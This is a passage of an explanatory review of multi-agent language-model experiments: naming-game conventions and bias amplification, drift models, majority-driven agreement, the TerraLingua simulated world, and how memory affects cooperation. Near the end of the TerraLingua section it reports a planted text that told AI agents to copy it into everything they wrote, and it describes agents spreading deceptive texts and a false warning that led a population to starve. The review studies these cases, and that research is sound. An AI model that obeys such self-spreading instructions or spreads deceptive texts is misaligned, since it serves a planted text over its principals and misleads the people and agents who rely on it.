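|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first-choice percentages differs significantly from 50%, but the outcomes for the three Llama models are far too lopsided to be luck. Claude's 26 to 14 split is weaker evidence, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

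The preference arises from how agents respond to their history. Ashery and colleagues traced it in Llama 3.1 by collecting the model's choices after every likely sequence of early interactions. After a match, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched to its partner's. It treated Q and M alike until it had two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents were choosing M 56% of the time overall, so their partners also encountered M more often.

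The researchers call this a collective bias because it does not appear when an agent chooses without a history. But it is still a property of the individual model, since a single agent given the right history would show it. Interaction creates those histories and then compounds the small difference, much as repeated rewriting compounded small biases in the telephone game.

Instruction training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, does not seem to be the source of this preference. In a version of Llama 3.1 without it, agents at first chose almost evenly between two random strings, but by the second interaction they chose one of them 63% of the time.

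### Overturning a convention

Once a population has agreed, its convention is usually stable. To measure this stability, the researchers started populations in full agreement and replaced some agents with a "committed minority" that always used the other letter. They looked for the smallest minority that got all the other agents to switch, within 30 rounds for most language models. This threshold is between 10% and 40% of the population in theoretical models and was about 25% in an earlier experiment with people.

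The thresholds for language models ranged much more widely. In a Llama 3 population of 48, a single committed agent could overturn an agreement on Q, but it took six to overturn one on M. Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents. With Llama 2, overturning M took 16 of 24 agents, a majority. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only ten times, or three times for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory.

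The letters Q and M are equally good for coordinating, yet one can be several times harder to dislodge than the other. A convention's persistence is therefore poor evidence that it serves the population better than the alternative would.

### Whether the models already know the game

The naming game has a large scientific literature, much of which is probably in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply be reproducing published results. They showed 14 models the description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models recognized a coordination game and answered that players should repeat a successful choice. Fewer models, though still many,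 predicted the final convergence.

Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the experiment's code narrows an agent's options after a match, as in the classic game, so repeating the successful word is trivial. They do not think disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, since a model could still recognize its structure. A convincing test would need either a game no model has seen or control over the training data.

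In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the experimenters say the narrowing of options is a standard part of the game and works the same way for every word, so it cannot explain why some words win more often. They add that it explains only why a pair agrees, but the puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different words come to share one.

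The researchers' best argument that the agents weren't just following a strategy from their training data relies on how the models answered when asked whether the opponent was one player or a whole population. Every model answered one player, in all five repetitions. With two players, the best strategy is to keep the first word that works. But if every agent in a population followed that strategy rigidly, different pairs would keep different words and the population would never agree. The agents must therefore have been adjusting to the partners they met. The success of committed minorities also suggests this, because an agent following a script would have kept the established word.

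This is a good reply to the claim that the agents were acting out a known ending. It is a weaker reply to the milder objection that training taught the models a rule that leads to agreement, such as "use what your partner used last time". The experimenters accept that possibility and do not consider it a problem. They seem to be right as far as self-organization is concerned, since a rule for pairs does not itself specify agreement across the population or determine which word wins. But because the models may have learned the rule in training, the experiment shows little about whether language models could invent one themselves.

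### How sampling alone produces agreement

Agreement does not require rewards either. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) studied a version of the game without rewards and built a mathematical model in which agents have no preference.

In this model, each of *N* agents holds a probability for each of *K* labels, and the probabilities add up to 1. We can write an agent's whole set of probabilities as *x*. At each exchange, a randomly chosen speaker draws one label according to its own probabilities and sends it to a randomly chosen listener. The listener then moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the message:

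*x*′ = (1 − *a*)*x* + *ay*

Here *y* is the message, with a 1 for the label sent and a 0 for every other label. The speaker's beliefs do not change.

Suppose eight agents can call something "Dog" or "Cat", each gives both labels a probability of 0.5, and *a* = 0.5. The first speaker has no preference but has to choose a label, and happens to choose "Dog". The listener's probability for "Dog" rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the average over all eight agents rises to 0.53125, which makes the next message slightly more likely to be "Dog".

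Tanaka measures agreement by polarization, *U*, the sum of the squares of the average probabilities. It equals 1/*K* when the population is evenly divided and 1 when everyone is certain of the same label. In the example, *U* rises from 0.5 to 0.53125² + 0.46875², or about 0.50195. It would have risen by the same amount if the speaker had said "Cat".

The general formula takes only a few steps:

1. One exchange changes the population's average belief by (*a*/*N*)(*y* − *x*), because only one agent in *N* moves.
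2. Squaring the new average gives the old *U*, plus a term proportional to *a*/*N*, plus (*a*²/*N*²) times the squared length of *y* − *x*.
3. From an even start, the middle term is zero, because every label has the same average probability and the changes in *x* add up to zero.
4. The squared length of *y* − *x* is (1 − 1/*K*)² for the label sent and 1/*K*² for each of the other *K* − 1 labels, which adds up to 1 − 1/*K*.

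The first exchange therefore raises polarization by (*a*²/*N*²)(1 − 1/*K*). If the speaker could send its exact probabilities instead of one label, *y* would equal *x* and nothing would change. The symmetry breaks because an undecided speaker must still name one label, and the listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence.

Neither label has an advantage in this process, so the population's probability for "Dog" stays the same on average, as the belief in the correct answer did in Choi and colleagues' model of debate. In any one run, the probability drifts at random and settles only when the agents are practically certain of the same label. This happens because Tanaka's listeners discount what they learned earlier. In the notebook where each entry copies the opening of a random earlier one, old entries keep their full weight, so the share of dated entries can settle at any value.

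To estimate how long this takes, Tanaka assumes that all agents have similar beliefs at any given time. Average polarization after *t* exchanges is then

*U* = 1 − (1 − 1/*K*) exp(−*a*²*t*/*N*²)

which gives a characteristic time of *N*²/*a*² exchanges, or *N*/*a*² rounds. After that time, average polarization with two labels has risen from 0.5 to about 0.82.

| With *K* = 2 and *a* = 0.5 | *N* = 8 | *N* = 800 |
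|---|---|---|
| Rise in polarization from the first exchange | 0.00195 | 0.000000195 |
| Characteristic time in exchanges | 256 | 2,560,000 |
| Characteristic time in rounds | 32 | 3,200 |
| Rounds until average polarization is 0.9 | about 52 | about 5,150 |

So a hundred times as many agents need 10,000 times as many exchanges. The agents' beliefs do spread apart somewhat, and in Tanaka's fuller equations this spread makes polarization rise about a third faster when *a* = 0.5, but it does not change how the time depends on *N*.

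### When a slight bias decides the winner

A model is rarely perfectly neutral between two labels. Tanaka models a slight bias as multiplying a speaker's odds of saying the favoured label by *e*^*h*. If *h* = 0.01, an otherwise undecided speaker says the favoured label 50.25% of the time, a preference that would take hundreds of thousands of trials to detect reliably in a single agent.

The bias matters when it acts faster than chance. It multiplies the population's odds in favour of "Cat" by *e* about every 1/(*ah*) rounds, which is 200 rounds in this example. Chance alone takes about *N*/*a*² rounds to bring the population to agreement. With eight agents that is 32 rounds, so the population has usually agreed by chance before the bias has had much effect. With 800 agents it is 3,200 rounds, and the bias determines the outcome. The two times are equal when *N* = *a*/*h*, which is 50 agents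 here.

Tanaka's formula for the probability that the favoured label wins from an even start is

1/(1 + exp(−Γ)), where Γ = *mNh*/*a*

and *m* is the number of labels a speaker draws for each message, so far one. The favoured label wins 54% of the time with 8 agents, 73% with 50, and practically always with 800. Sending more labels per message has the same effect as adding agents, because the listener gets a more accurate picture of the speaker's beliefs.

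A larger *a* weakens the bias, even though agents that adapt more strongly also respond more to a biased message. Their response grows in proportion to *a*, but the variance from sampling grows with *a*², so the outcome depends more on chance when agents change their minds readily. Evolutionary biologists use neutral models to study the same balance between drift and selection.

Tanaka tested this with GPT-4o and the labels "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but with 800, a weak preference consistently made "Cat" win. Between those sizes, "Cat" became more likely to win as the number of agents increased.

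A second set of tests, with both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, used three meaningless five-letter labels and groups of *N* = 2 to 32 agents. Early polarization fell roughly as 1/*N*², and the time to agreement grew roughly as *N*², as the model predicts. When GPT-4o agents in groups of four sent *m* labels at once, with *m* up to four, early polarization fell roughly as 1/*m*.

Among these results, the evidence is weakest for how long agreement takes. Tanaka ran each group size only five times, stopped each run after 30*N* exchanges, and left out runs in which the group had not agreed by then. This probably removed many of the slow runs in the larger groups.

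### How group size changes the winner

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examined group size in the naming game with rewards. Running thousands of language-model agents would have been too expensive, so the researchers measured a model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history of interactions, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. This was feasible because an agent with two words and a memory of five interactions can have only 1,365 different histories. Direct runs with language models gave closely matching results.

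They tested four models on eleven pairs of words that earlier work had found prone to bias. In populations of 24, interaction changed the initial preference in three ways:

- *It amplified a preference.* The population chose the word that agents already favoured, but far more consistently.
- *It created one.* Agents had no initial preference, but most populations chose the same word.
- *It reversed one.* Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

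The convention a population settled on depended as much on the model as on the words. For "her" and "his", agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the probability that the population would settle on "African" rose with its size:

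| Agents | Probability of "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from 2 agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen with "Black" and "White"). Large Llama populations sometimes never agreed, for example on "less" or "more". According to the researchers' equations for an infinite population, full agreement on either of these words is unstable, so the population moves away from it and stays mixed.

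These results support Tanaka's main prediction that luck matters less as groups grow, but they do not fit the exact formula. If Γ grew in proportion to *N*, the log-odds for "African" would be about 33 times as large with 100 agents as with 3, but they are only about 10 times as large. Agreement is also faster than drift alone would produce. Flint and colleagues report that in populations of intermediate size, the typical number of rounds needed to agree grows only with the logarithm of *N*, whereas under drift it grows with *N* itself.

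Conformity probably explains both differences. Speakers in Tanaka's basic model use a word in proportion to their belief in it, but rewarded agents may favour the most common word in their memory more strongly than its share warrants. A word with an early lead then gains quickly, even if no agent inherently prefers it. This speeds up agreement and gives a slight bias less time to affect which word wins. Tanaka considers this kind of effect in an extension of the model where speakers exaggerate their current leanings.

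It is unclear how far these findings apply elsewhere. Flint and colleagues chose word pairs because those pairs were prone to bias, every population used a single model, and any agent could meet any other. When agents could add short explanations for their choices, preferences still emerged and grew stronger with group size, but the researchers have not yet tested whether reversals also occur there.

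### A thousand agents and a visible majority

Conformity is easier to study when every agent can see the whole group. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested ten models this way. A group starts evenly split between two meaningless options, such as "k" and "z". At each step, one agent reads a list of all the others and the option each supports, then states which one it supports. The agent has no memory, gains nothing from agreeing, and is not told to follow the majority, although the prompt calls the others its "friends".

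Models often prefer one name to the other, especially when the names are words like "yes" and "no". The researchers therefore named the options with neutral letters and randomly swapped the names between steps, which cancelled most of the remaining preference. By design, luck decides which option wins, and the experiment tests only whether the group can agree.

The agents' choices followed a formula that physicists use for magnets. Let *d* be the difference between the two options' shares, so that *d* = 0.2 when 60% support one and 40% the other. An agent then chooses the majority's option with probability

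½(1 + tanh(*βd*))

where *β*, the "majority force", depends on the model and the group size. With *β* = 2 and a 60:40 split, this probability is 69%. If *β* is below 1, the group stays near an even split. If it is above 1, a majority forms, but some agents may keep dissenting.

Larger groups need a stronger force *β* to reach full agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* agents produces about *Ne*^(−2*β*) dissenters per round. This number falls below one only if *β* exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But *β* tends to fall as the group grows. Each model therefore has a critical group size, beyond which full agreement would take impractically long.

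*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) gives estimates of the largest group that can reach agreement: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested, so its limit is unknown. More capable models generally agreed in larger groups, and some exceeded the 150 to 300 people that a human can supposedly keep in a stable social network. The comparison is loose because people in such networks do not coordinate by reading a list of everyone's opinions.

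These limits may be compatible with Flint and colleagues' finding that larger populations became more predictable. An agent in the naming game remembers five interactions regardless of population size, while De Marzo's agents must read a list that grows with the group. The critical size may therefore depend partly on how well a model reads a long list. A simple test would be to give De Marzo's agents only the percentages.

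De Marzo has warned that groups of well-behaved agents could agree on wrong decisions, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. This experiment makes that plausible, since its agents followed the majority even though its choice was arbitrary. But the experiment did not test the warning, because neither option was wrong and the agents had no other information to weigh against the majority.

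### Inferring the cause of an agreement

The agents in these experiments did coordinate, since they changed their choices in response to others, and committed agents could sometimes win over a whole population. But we can't tell from agreement alone whether the agents pooled information or had a good reason for their choice. The winning word may be an accident of the first few exchanges, or it may reflect a bias too small to notice in any one agent.

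Restarting a population many times helps to separate these explanations, but the results are easy to misread because they also depend on the population's size. Suppose that the twenty agents who share the notebook have a very slight preference for dated entries, with *h* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.5, and that Tanaka's model describes them. Dated entries would win in about 60% of restarts, and an observer would need roughly 200 restarts to distinguish this reliably from a coin toss. With 2,000 agents and the same slight preference, dated entries would win practically every time. Agents may therefore have a preference even when the winner varies, and a convention can win every time without being much better than the alternatives.

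Researchers can learn more about why a population settled on a convention by changing the size of the group, swapping the names of the options, and giving single agents the histories that arise in the population. If a lone agent with such a history already leans towards the option that eventually wins, the population has amplified a tendency of the model. If swapping the names changes which option wins, the agents were responding to the names rather than what they stood for.

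Even when a convention has a known cause, reaching it is a limited achievement. The agents chose from a fixed list, and in most cases the population stopped changing once it had agreed. These experiments show that language-model agents can organize themselves without a leader, but the naming game gives them no way to build on the convention they reach.

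## What happens in one simulated world when conditions are changed one at a time?

Paolo and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant built *TerraLingua*, a simulated world in which more can change than in the naming game. Its agents search for food, have offspring, and write texts that others can find and that remain after the agents die. The researchers ran this world under eight sets of conditions. Most of the comparisons are ablations, which remove or change one component to see what depends on it.

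### The rules of the world

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Some cells hold food, which can spoil. Each run starts with 20 agents in random places, and each agent has 50 units of energy and 100 steps to live. Each step uses one unit of energy. An agent eats by walking onto food, and dies when its energy or its time runs out.

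Agents reproduce alone, which uses 50 units plus anything they give the child. In the example prompts, a piece of food provides 10 units. An agent that lives for all 100 steps and has one child starts with 50 units and uses 150, so it needs to find about ten pieces of food.

The child inherits its parent's personality, a set of scores for traits such as honesty, agreeableness, openness, dominance and the desire to reproduce. Most traits are scored from −1 to 1. Each score has a 50% chance of mutating by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The scores affect behaviour only through the agent's prompt, which lists and explains them.

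Agents see only nearby cells. They can send free messages to everyone in those cells, and give energy to other agents or steal it from them. They can also create artifacts, which are named texts of up to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) that stay in the world for as long as their creator chooses, possibly forever. An agent in the same cell as an artifact sees its text and can edit it, destroy it or carry it away. Agents can therefore coordinate through traces left in a shared environment, which is called stigmergy.

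However, the artifacts are only text, so a note can record where food is but cannot store food or transfer energy. Positions are relative to the agent's own cell, so "Food is at (6,6)" is correct only for an agent that reads the note where it was written, and only until the food is eaten. Paolo and colleagues argue that the design mirrors Soros and Stanley's four conditions for open-ended evolution, with the agents providing heredity and the artifacts providing a culture that can grow.

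### One agent, one step

One published prompt is for an agent called being2, early in its life. Its scores make it very sociable (0.98), dominant (0.87) and disagreeable (−0.83). It has 59 units of energy and 99 steps left. The prompt lists six pieces of food and two other agents within sight. One of them, being12, has said it is heading for some food, and the other, being15, has introduced itself as friendly.

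The prompt also contains the previous step's observation and action, and a short note being2 wrote to itself about an attempt to steal 10 units from being12. According to the general instructions, being2 has no set goal and may explore, cooperate, fight or do anything else it likes.

The model must choose exactly one action and may add a message. Being2 can now move, give energy, take energy, create an artifact or reproduce. It chooses to take another 20 units of energy from being12, sends no message, and writes a new note about the theft. The simulation collects all agents' choices, then carries them out in random order. If the theft succeeds, being2 will have 78 units at the next step. It will then see its new note and a record of this step, but nothing earlier unless the note mentions it.

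### Survival under eight conditions

Every agent ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 2025 model with 32 billion weights. The researchers ran each condition five times, for up to 3,000 steps, or thirty full lifespans. A run ended early if all the agents died.

| Condition | Difference from the baseline | Average duration (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Scarce, clustered food; one past step in the prompt; minimal instructions; free, visible artifacts | 1,671 | 5.31 |
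| Long history | 20 past steps in the prompt | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundant food | Plentiful, evenly spread food, and 20 past steps in the prompt | 419 | 3.70 |
| Creative instructions | A prompt that urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
| No motivation | A prompt with only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Invisible artifacts | Agents can create artifacts but cannot see or use them afterwards | 2,251 | 3.29 |
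| Costly artifacts | Each artifact costs 10 units of energy | – | – |
| No personality | No trait scores | – | – |

Paolo and colleagues plot the last two conditions but don't give averages. They do list costly artifacts among the conditions in which populations died out quickly.

With five runs per condition, even fairly large differences in duration may be due to chance. If one run reaches 3,000 steps instead of dying out after 100, its condition's average rises by 580 steps, which is the full difference between the baseline and the condition with invisible artifacts.

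The effect of the creative instructions is much clearer. The five runs lasted an average of only 108 steps, barely more than one lifespan. The researchers used a language model to label the agents' actions, and it counted 4.22 instances of artifact creation per agent, but only 0.25 of foraging and 0.018 of reproduction. The founders probably died without replacing themselves, some from hunger and the rest from old age. Their instructions were to balance survival with creative expression, and did not mention offspring.

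Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, cites this condition as a case where more output made a society less stable. That is true of these runs, but creativity need not make societies less stable in general. A prompt that asked agents both to innovate and to have children might give a different result.

Removing the motivational text hardly changed how long populations lasted, but it more than halved the number of artifacts per agent. The baseline instructions list possible goals and describe the effects of artifacts as still to be discovered. Some of the cultural activity in the baseline was therefore a response to the prompt. Agents without this text still wrote an average of 2.33 artifacts, so they did not need it to start writing.

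A longer history cut the average duration by more than half. Paolo and colleagues attribute this to cognitive load, meaning that agents made worse decisions when their prompts were longer. This is plausible, since models recall the contents of a full context window less accurately. A stronger model might have been hindered less or even benefited, but no condition varied the model.

The condition with abundant food also had the longer history, so it should be compared with the long-history condition rather than the baseline. Its average duration was 45% lower than with a long history alone, and 75% lower than in the baseline. It is still surprising that populations with plenty to eat died out sooner. But agents cannot live beyond 100 steps however much they eat, so even a well-fed population dies out if too few of its members reproduce.

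### Why populations that could not read lasted longest

The populations with invisible artifacts had the longest average duration, although hiding shared records should shorten the runs if those records help agents survive. Paolo and colleagues again suggest cognitive load as the explanation, because the agents had less to read. There are at least two other possible explanations. An agent gets one action per step, so one that cannot pick up or edit artifacts has more steps left for finding food. Agents also cannot be misled by artifacts they cannot see.

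Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes a run in which an agent left a vague warning at the start that unknown dangers might be present. By step 9, a version of the warning had become an instruction not to approach food, and by step 35 it had become a claim that all food areas were fatal. There was no danger, but agents gave each other energy to produce more warnings, collected less food, and eventually starved even though food was plentiful.

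In another run, one agent claimed a territory at the first step and demanded obedience. Rivals formed a "peace alliance", and the two sides captured and recaptured an artifact called alliance_marker 31 times. For about 70 steps the population mostly wrote manifestos and counter-manifestos, and fed and reproduced little. These runs show that artifacts can harm a population, but because Cognizant does not name their conditions, we can't tell how often this happened in the baseline.

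A further condition could separate the explanations by replacing artifacts with unrelated text of the same length. Agents would have as much to read but nothing to learn from or be misled by. If those populations died out as early as the baseline populations, the amount of reading would be the likelier cause.

### Little novelty, long lines of descent

A single run could produce thousands of artifacts, so the researchers had language models analyse them afterwards, in a system they call the AI Anthropologist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each new artifact with all earlier ones from the same run and scored its novelty from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged five such scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 read what the creator had seen, remembered and reasoned, and inferred which earlier artifacts had influenced the new one. A chain of such influences is called a lineage.

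Most artifacts scored zero for novelty in every condition. In the baseline, 0.19% scored in the range the researchers call medium (above 3 and up to 4.2), and 0.21% scored higher. Yet across baseline runs, the longest lineage had an average depth of 175.

The table below adds a rough correction for run length, which is the average longest lineage divided by the average duration. A dash means Paolo and colleagues give no number.

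| Condition | Artifacts with high novelty | Longest lineage | Longest lineage per 100 steps | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.21% | 175 | 10 | 0.68 |
| Long history | – | 200 | 26 | – |
| Abundant food | 1.06% | 102 | 24 | 0.63 |
| No motivation | – | 152 | 10 | – |
| Invisible artifacts | 0.12% | 51 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Creative instructions | 0.19% | – | – | 0.73 |
| Costly artifacts | 0.98% | – | – | 0.60 |
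| No personality | – | – | – | 0.68 |

The novelty column favours short runs. The first artifact in a run has no predecessors, and one that read "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5. Later artifacts are compared with a growing list of earlier ones. If every run produced ten highly novel artifacts near the start and none afterwards, they would make up 1% of a run with 1,000 artifacts and 0.2% of a run with 5,000. This effect could explain much of the apparent advantage of the abundant food and costly artifacts conditions, in which populations died out early.

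Some of the percentages are also based on very few artifacts. With creative instructions, about 20 agents created nearly ten artifacts each, or roughly 200 per run, and 0.19% of that is less than one artifact. Unless the researchers scored edited versions separately, the comparison with the baseline is almost meaningless.

An artifact can also score high without working. An "Energy Sharing Hub" scored 4, although according to its text it would transfer 10 units of energy when activated, which no artifact in this world can do. The scoring model rated the idea, and any effect on the agents would show up in other measurements.

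Lineages are better evidence that agents built on earlier work, though a long one may contain little innovation or improvement. If artifacts of medium or high novelty were spread evenly, a baseline lineage of 175 would contain fewer than one of them. Much of it could be small edits to the same kind of notice. A series of survival guides is one of the more convincing examples. It began with simple advice, then added ways to coordinate, and later combined several guides into one. But the food warning that led a population to starve also developed through repeated revisions.

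The contrast between visible and invisible artifacts is the strongest result here. Lineages in the baseline, where agents could see artifacts, were more than three times as deep as those without visible artifacts. The baseline runs were shorter, so extra time cannot explain the greater depth. Part of the difference follows from the method, because the model that inferred ancestry used information about what each creator had seen, and creators in the runs without visible artifacts had seen none. The depth of 51 in those runs suggests how deep a lineage can appear when agents rely on messages and their own notes, or when the model counts resemblance as descent.

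The corrected numbers are also evidence against the researchers' conclusion that culture grows when agents store memory in the world and that expanding the context did not help. Populations with a long history had the deepest lineages of all, in less than half the time. They did have fewer hubs, which are artifacts that drew on many earlier ones and influenced many later ones. A longer history may therefore have made populations die out sooner without making the surviving agents worse at building on each other's texts.

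Lineages deepened at almost the same rate with abundant food as with a long history. They ended up about half as deep, but the runs were also little more than half as long, so the difference in depth may not mean that agents in a rich world build less on earlier work. These rates are only approximate, since lineages may grow faster at the start than later.

The researchers measured an artifact's complexity by combining the rarity of its words, its compressed size, how poorly the older model GPT-2 predicted it, and how deeply its sentences were nested. This doesn't require a model to judge the artifacts, but elaborate writing scores high whether or not anyone uses it. The creative populations scored highest, though they barely outlasted their founders. The baseline scored 0.68, compared with 0.60 when artifacts were invisible. This could be because agents elaborated on earlier texts, or only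 because seeing artifacts encouraged them to write longer ones.

### Cooperation, roles and aggression

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the behaviour of individual agents and of communities. It chose from a fixed list of labels, quoted the log as evidence, and then checked the labels in a second pass. Communities were sets of agents that interacted often or in important ways over the whole run, whether as friends or enemies. The numbers below are average counts of labels, adjusted for the number of agents, so they allow comparison between conditions but do not measure how strong a behaviour was.

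Agents generally cooperated more than they fought, which the researchers think is partly because developers train many models to be helpful. When artifacts were invisible, communities had the lowest scores for collective memory (0.547) and division of labour (0.213). Individual altruism fell to 0.31, and individual aggression reached its highest level, 0.12. Agents also stole energy far more often than in other conditions.

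These results suggest that shared texts help agents cooperate and keep to roles. In one community, a guide assigned exploration to agents with high openness and route planning to conscientious ones. But the label for collective memory includes storing information in artifacts, so hiding the artifacts was bound to lower that measure. The increase in theft is harder to explain this way. Agents may have stolen more because they lacked shared agreements, as the researchers believe, or because not using artifacts left them more actions for other things.

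Cultural norms, however, were most frequent when artifacts were invisible (0.63), so agents could evidently spread rules through messages alone. Paolo and colleagues suspect that these norms did not last, which would explain why agents kept forming new ones, but a count of norms does not measure how long each survived.

The interaction network needs another correction for time. Populations with invisible artifacts formed the most communities, 16.6 on average, and only 5% of possible pairs of agents interacted, compared with 15% when food was abundant. The researchers take this as a sign of fragmentation. But their network includes every agent that lived during a run, and two agents born a thousand steps apart can never meet. Longer runs therefore tend to have sparser networks and more communities even if nothing else differs.

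When food was abundant, communities showed the most aggression (0.33) and the most displays of dominance (0.367). Both figures were higher than in the baseline and the long-history condition, so the longer history alone does not explain them. The researchers think agents with less need to cooperate began to defend territory. Evenly spread food may also have brought agents into contact with more strangers, since a smaller share of their interactions took place within their own community.

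The texts agents write can make a population look more organized than it was. Late in one run, agents wrote some artifacts that ordered all agents to report to a command hub, others that called for freedom from mandates, and one that threatened to punish unauthorized collaboration. Such orders are evidence of government only if agents obeyed them, and the religions on Moltbook raise the same problem.

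The artifact CollaborationStrategy01 is a better candidate for an institution, because later generations kept a rule and punished agents that broke it. According to Cognizant, the artifact was at the centre of a community that shared energy for more than 35 generations. When one agent spread deceptive texts, others destroyed the texts, told each other to follow the original strategy, and took energy from agents they considered disruptive. The lab picked out this single case, so it shows that such an arrangement can form but not that the conditions usually produce one.

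### The missing test of selection

Agents died and reproduced in all eight conditions, so the experiments cannot show whether culture in this world depends on selection or whether twenty agents that never died would have accumulated the same artifacts. Varying the amount of food does not answer this question either, because agents needed to eat in every condition.

The condition without personalities came closest to testing the effect of selection among agents, because it removed the inherited differences that selection could act on. Artifacts were as complex as in the baseline, so there is no sign that inherited personality mattered for complexity. But removing the personality scores also made the agents more alike from the start. A cleaner test would keep the scores and give each newborn a random set instead of a mutated copy of its parent's. Populations would then be just as varied, but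 successful agents could not pass on their traits.

Artifacts might also undergo selection, since agents copy some and ignore others. On average, 41% of the agents in an artifact's own community read it, compared with 6% of outsiders. Location, rather than preference, could explain this gap, because agents have to be near an artifact to read it and members of a community tend to meet in the same places. A neutral baseline for detecting selection would have agents choose at random which artifacts within reach to reuse.

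Cognizant opened a version of the world to the public in July 2026. Users choose from several companies' models, write their agents' instructions and can plant their own artifacts. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) reports that about 28 generations of one family wrote nearly 6,000 poems. The family's founder had a name but no personality instructions. This suggests that long traditions are not limited to the model used in the original experiments, but too many things varied at once to tell what sustained them.

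One text in the public world contained an instruction to copy it into every artifact the reader created. It spread to 587 artifacts and 128 agents in seven families. This looks like selection for being copied, similar to the selection for fast self-copying programs in Tierra. The text could have spread this way without helping any of its readers. Planting the same text in several worlds, with and without the instruction, would show how much of its spread the instruction caused.

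## Do memory and shared records help a population build on its past?

TerraLingua's agents died out sooner when they saw more of their own past, and they built less on earlier texts when they could not read each other's artifacts. Both changes affected memory, but the word covers three different things:

- *History* is a list of past events that the surrounding software puts in an agent's prompt. The agent does not choose what it contains.
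- *Private notes* are texts that an agent writes for itself and reads later. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes an influential early design, Generative Agents, in which agents stored their experiences in ordinary language, retrieved the relevant ones and drew general reflections from them.
- *Shared records* are texts, programs or other objects that all agents can read and change. They can outlast the agents that made them.

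In the notebook example, the notebook is a shared record. A list of yesterday's exchanges in each agent's prompt would be history, and a diary would be private notes.

A population can become orderly without memory or shared records. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) treated each query to a model as a particle with information only about its neighbours, and order arose across the collective. Order alone is therefore not evidence that agents have used their past. Such evidence would have to show that later products depend on earlier ones.

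### How a longer history ended cooperation

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, placed 100 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on a plane of 500 by 500 units whose edges wrap around. At each of 500 steps, an agent can move up to 20 units and plays the prisoner's dilemma with every agent within 50 units. Each agent in a pair gains 1 point if both cooperate and loses 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 2 points and the other loses 2. An agent scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Gains and losses shrink with distance, so close neighbours' choices matter most.

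The researchers prompted agents to maximize their total payoff, and told them where their neighbours were and whether each was currently cooperating. They varied how many past encounters with each neighbour the prompt listed. They ran each condition ten times with agents that had random scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and three times with agents that had no scores.

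| Past encounters shown per neighbour | Cooperation, with personalities | Average neighbours, with personalities | Cooperation, without personalities | Average neighbours, without personalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 | 96% | 15.8 |
| 1 | 26% | 3.75 | 83% | 7.12 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.65 | 75% | 7.58 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.48 | 51% | 7.12 |

Agents with personalities but no memory of past encounters gathered in a large cooperating cluster. When agents remembered one encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and when they remembered three, they soon scattered and defected. These scattered agents had slightly fewer neighbours than the roughly 3.1 expected from random placement, so they were keeping apart. This made sense because an agent loses points among defectors but not on its own.

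The "long" history was only three encounters per neighbour, so an overfull context window is an unlikely explanation. Hishiki and colleagues compare the result to the "punishment trap" of earlier mathematical models, in which records of past defections lock agents into retaliating against each other. Their simulation makes this trap easy to enter because it randomly flips 3% of agents' choices. If an agent has 17 neighbours that all choose to cooperate, it has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one defection when it sees only their current moves, and about an 87% chance when it also sees the last three from each. If it retaliates, its own defection then appears in its neighbours' histories for the next three encounters.

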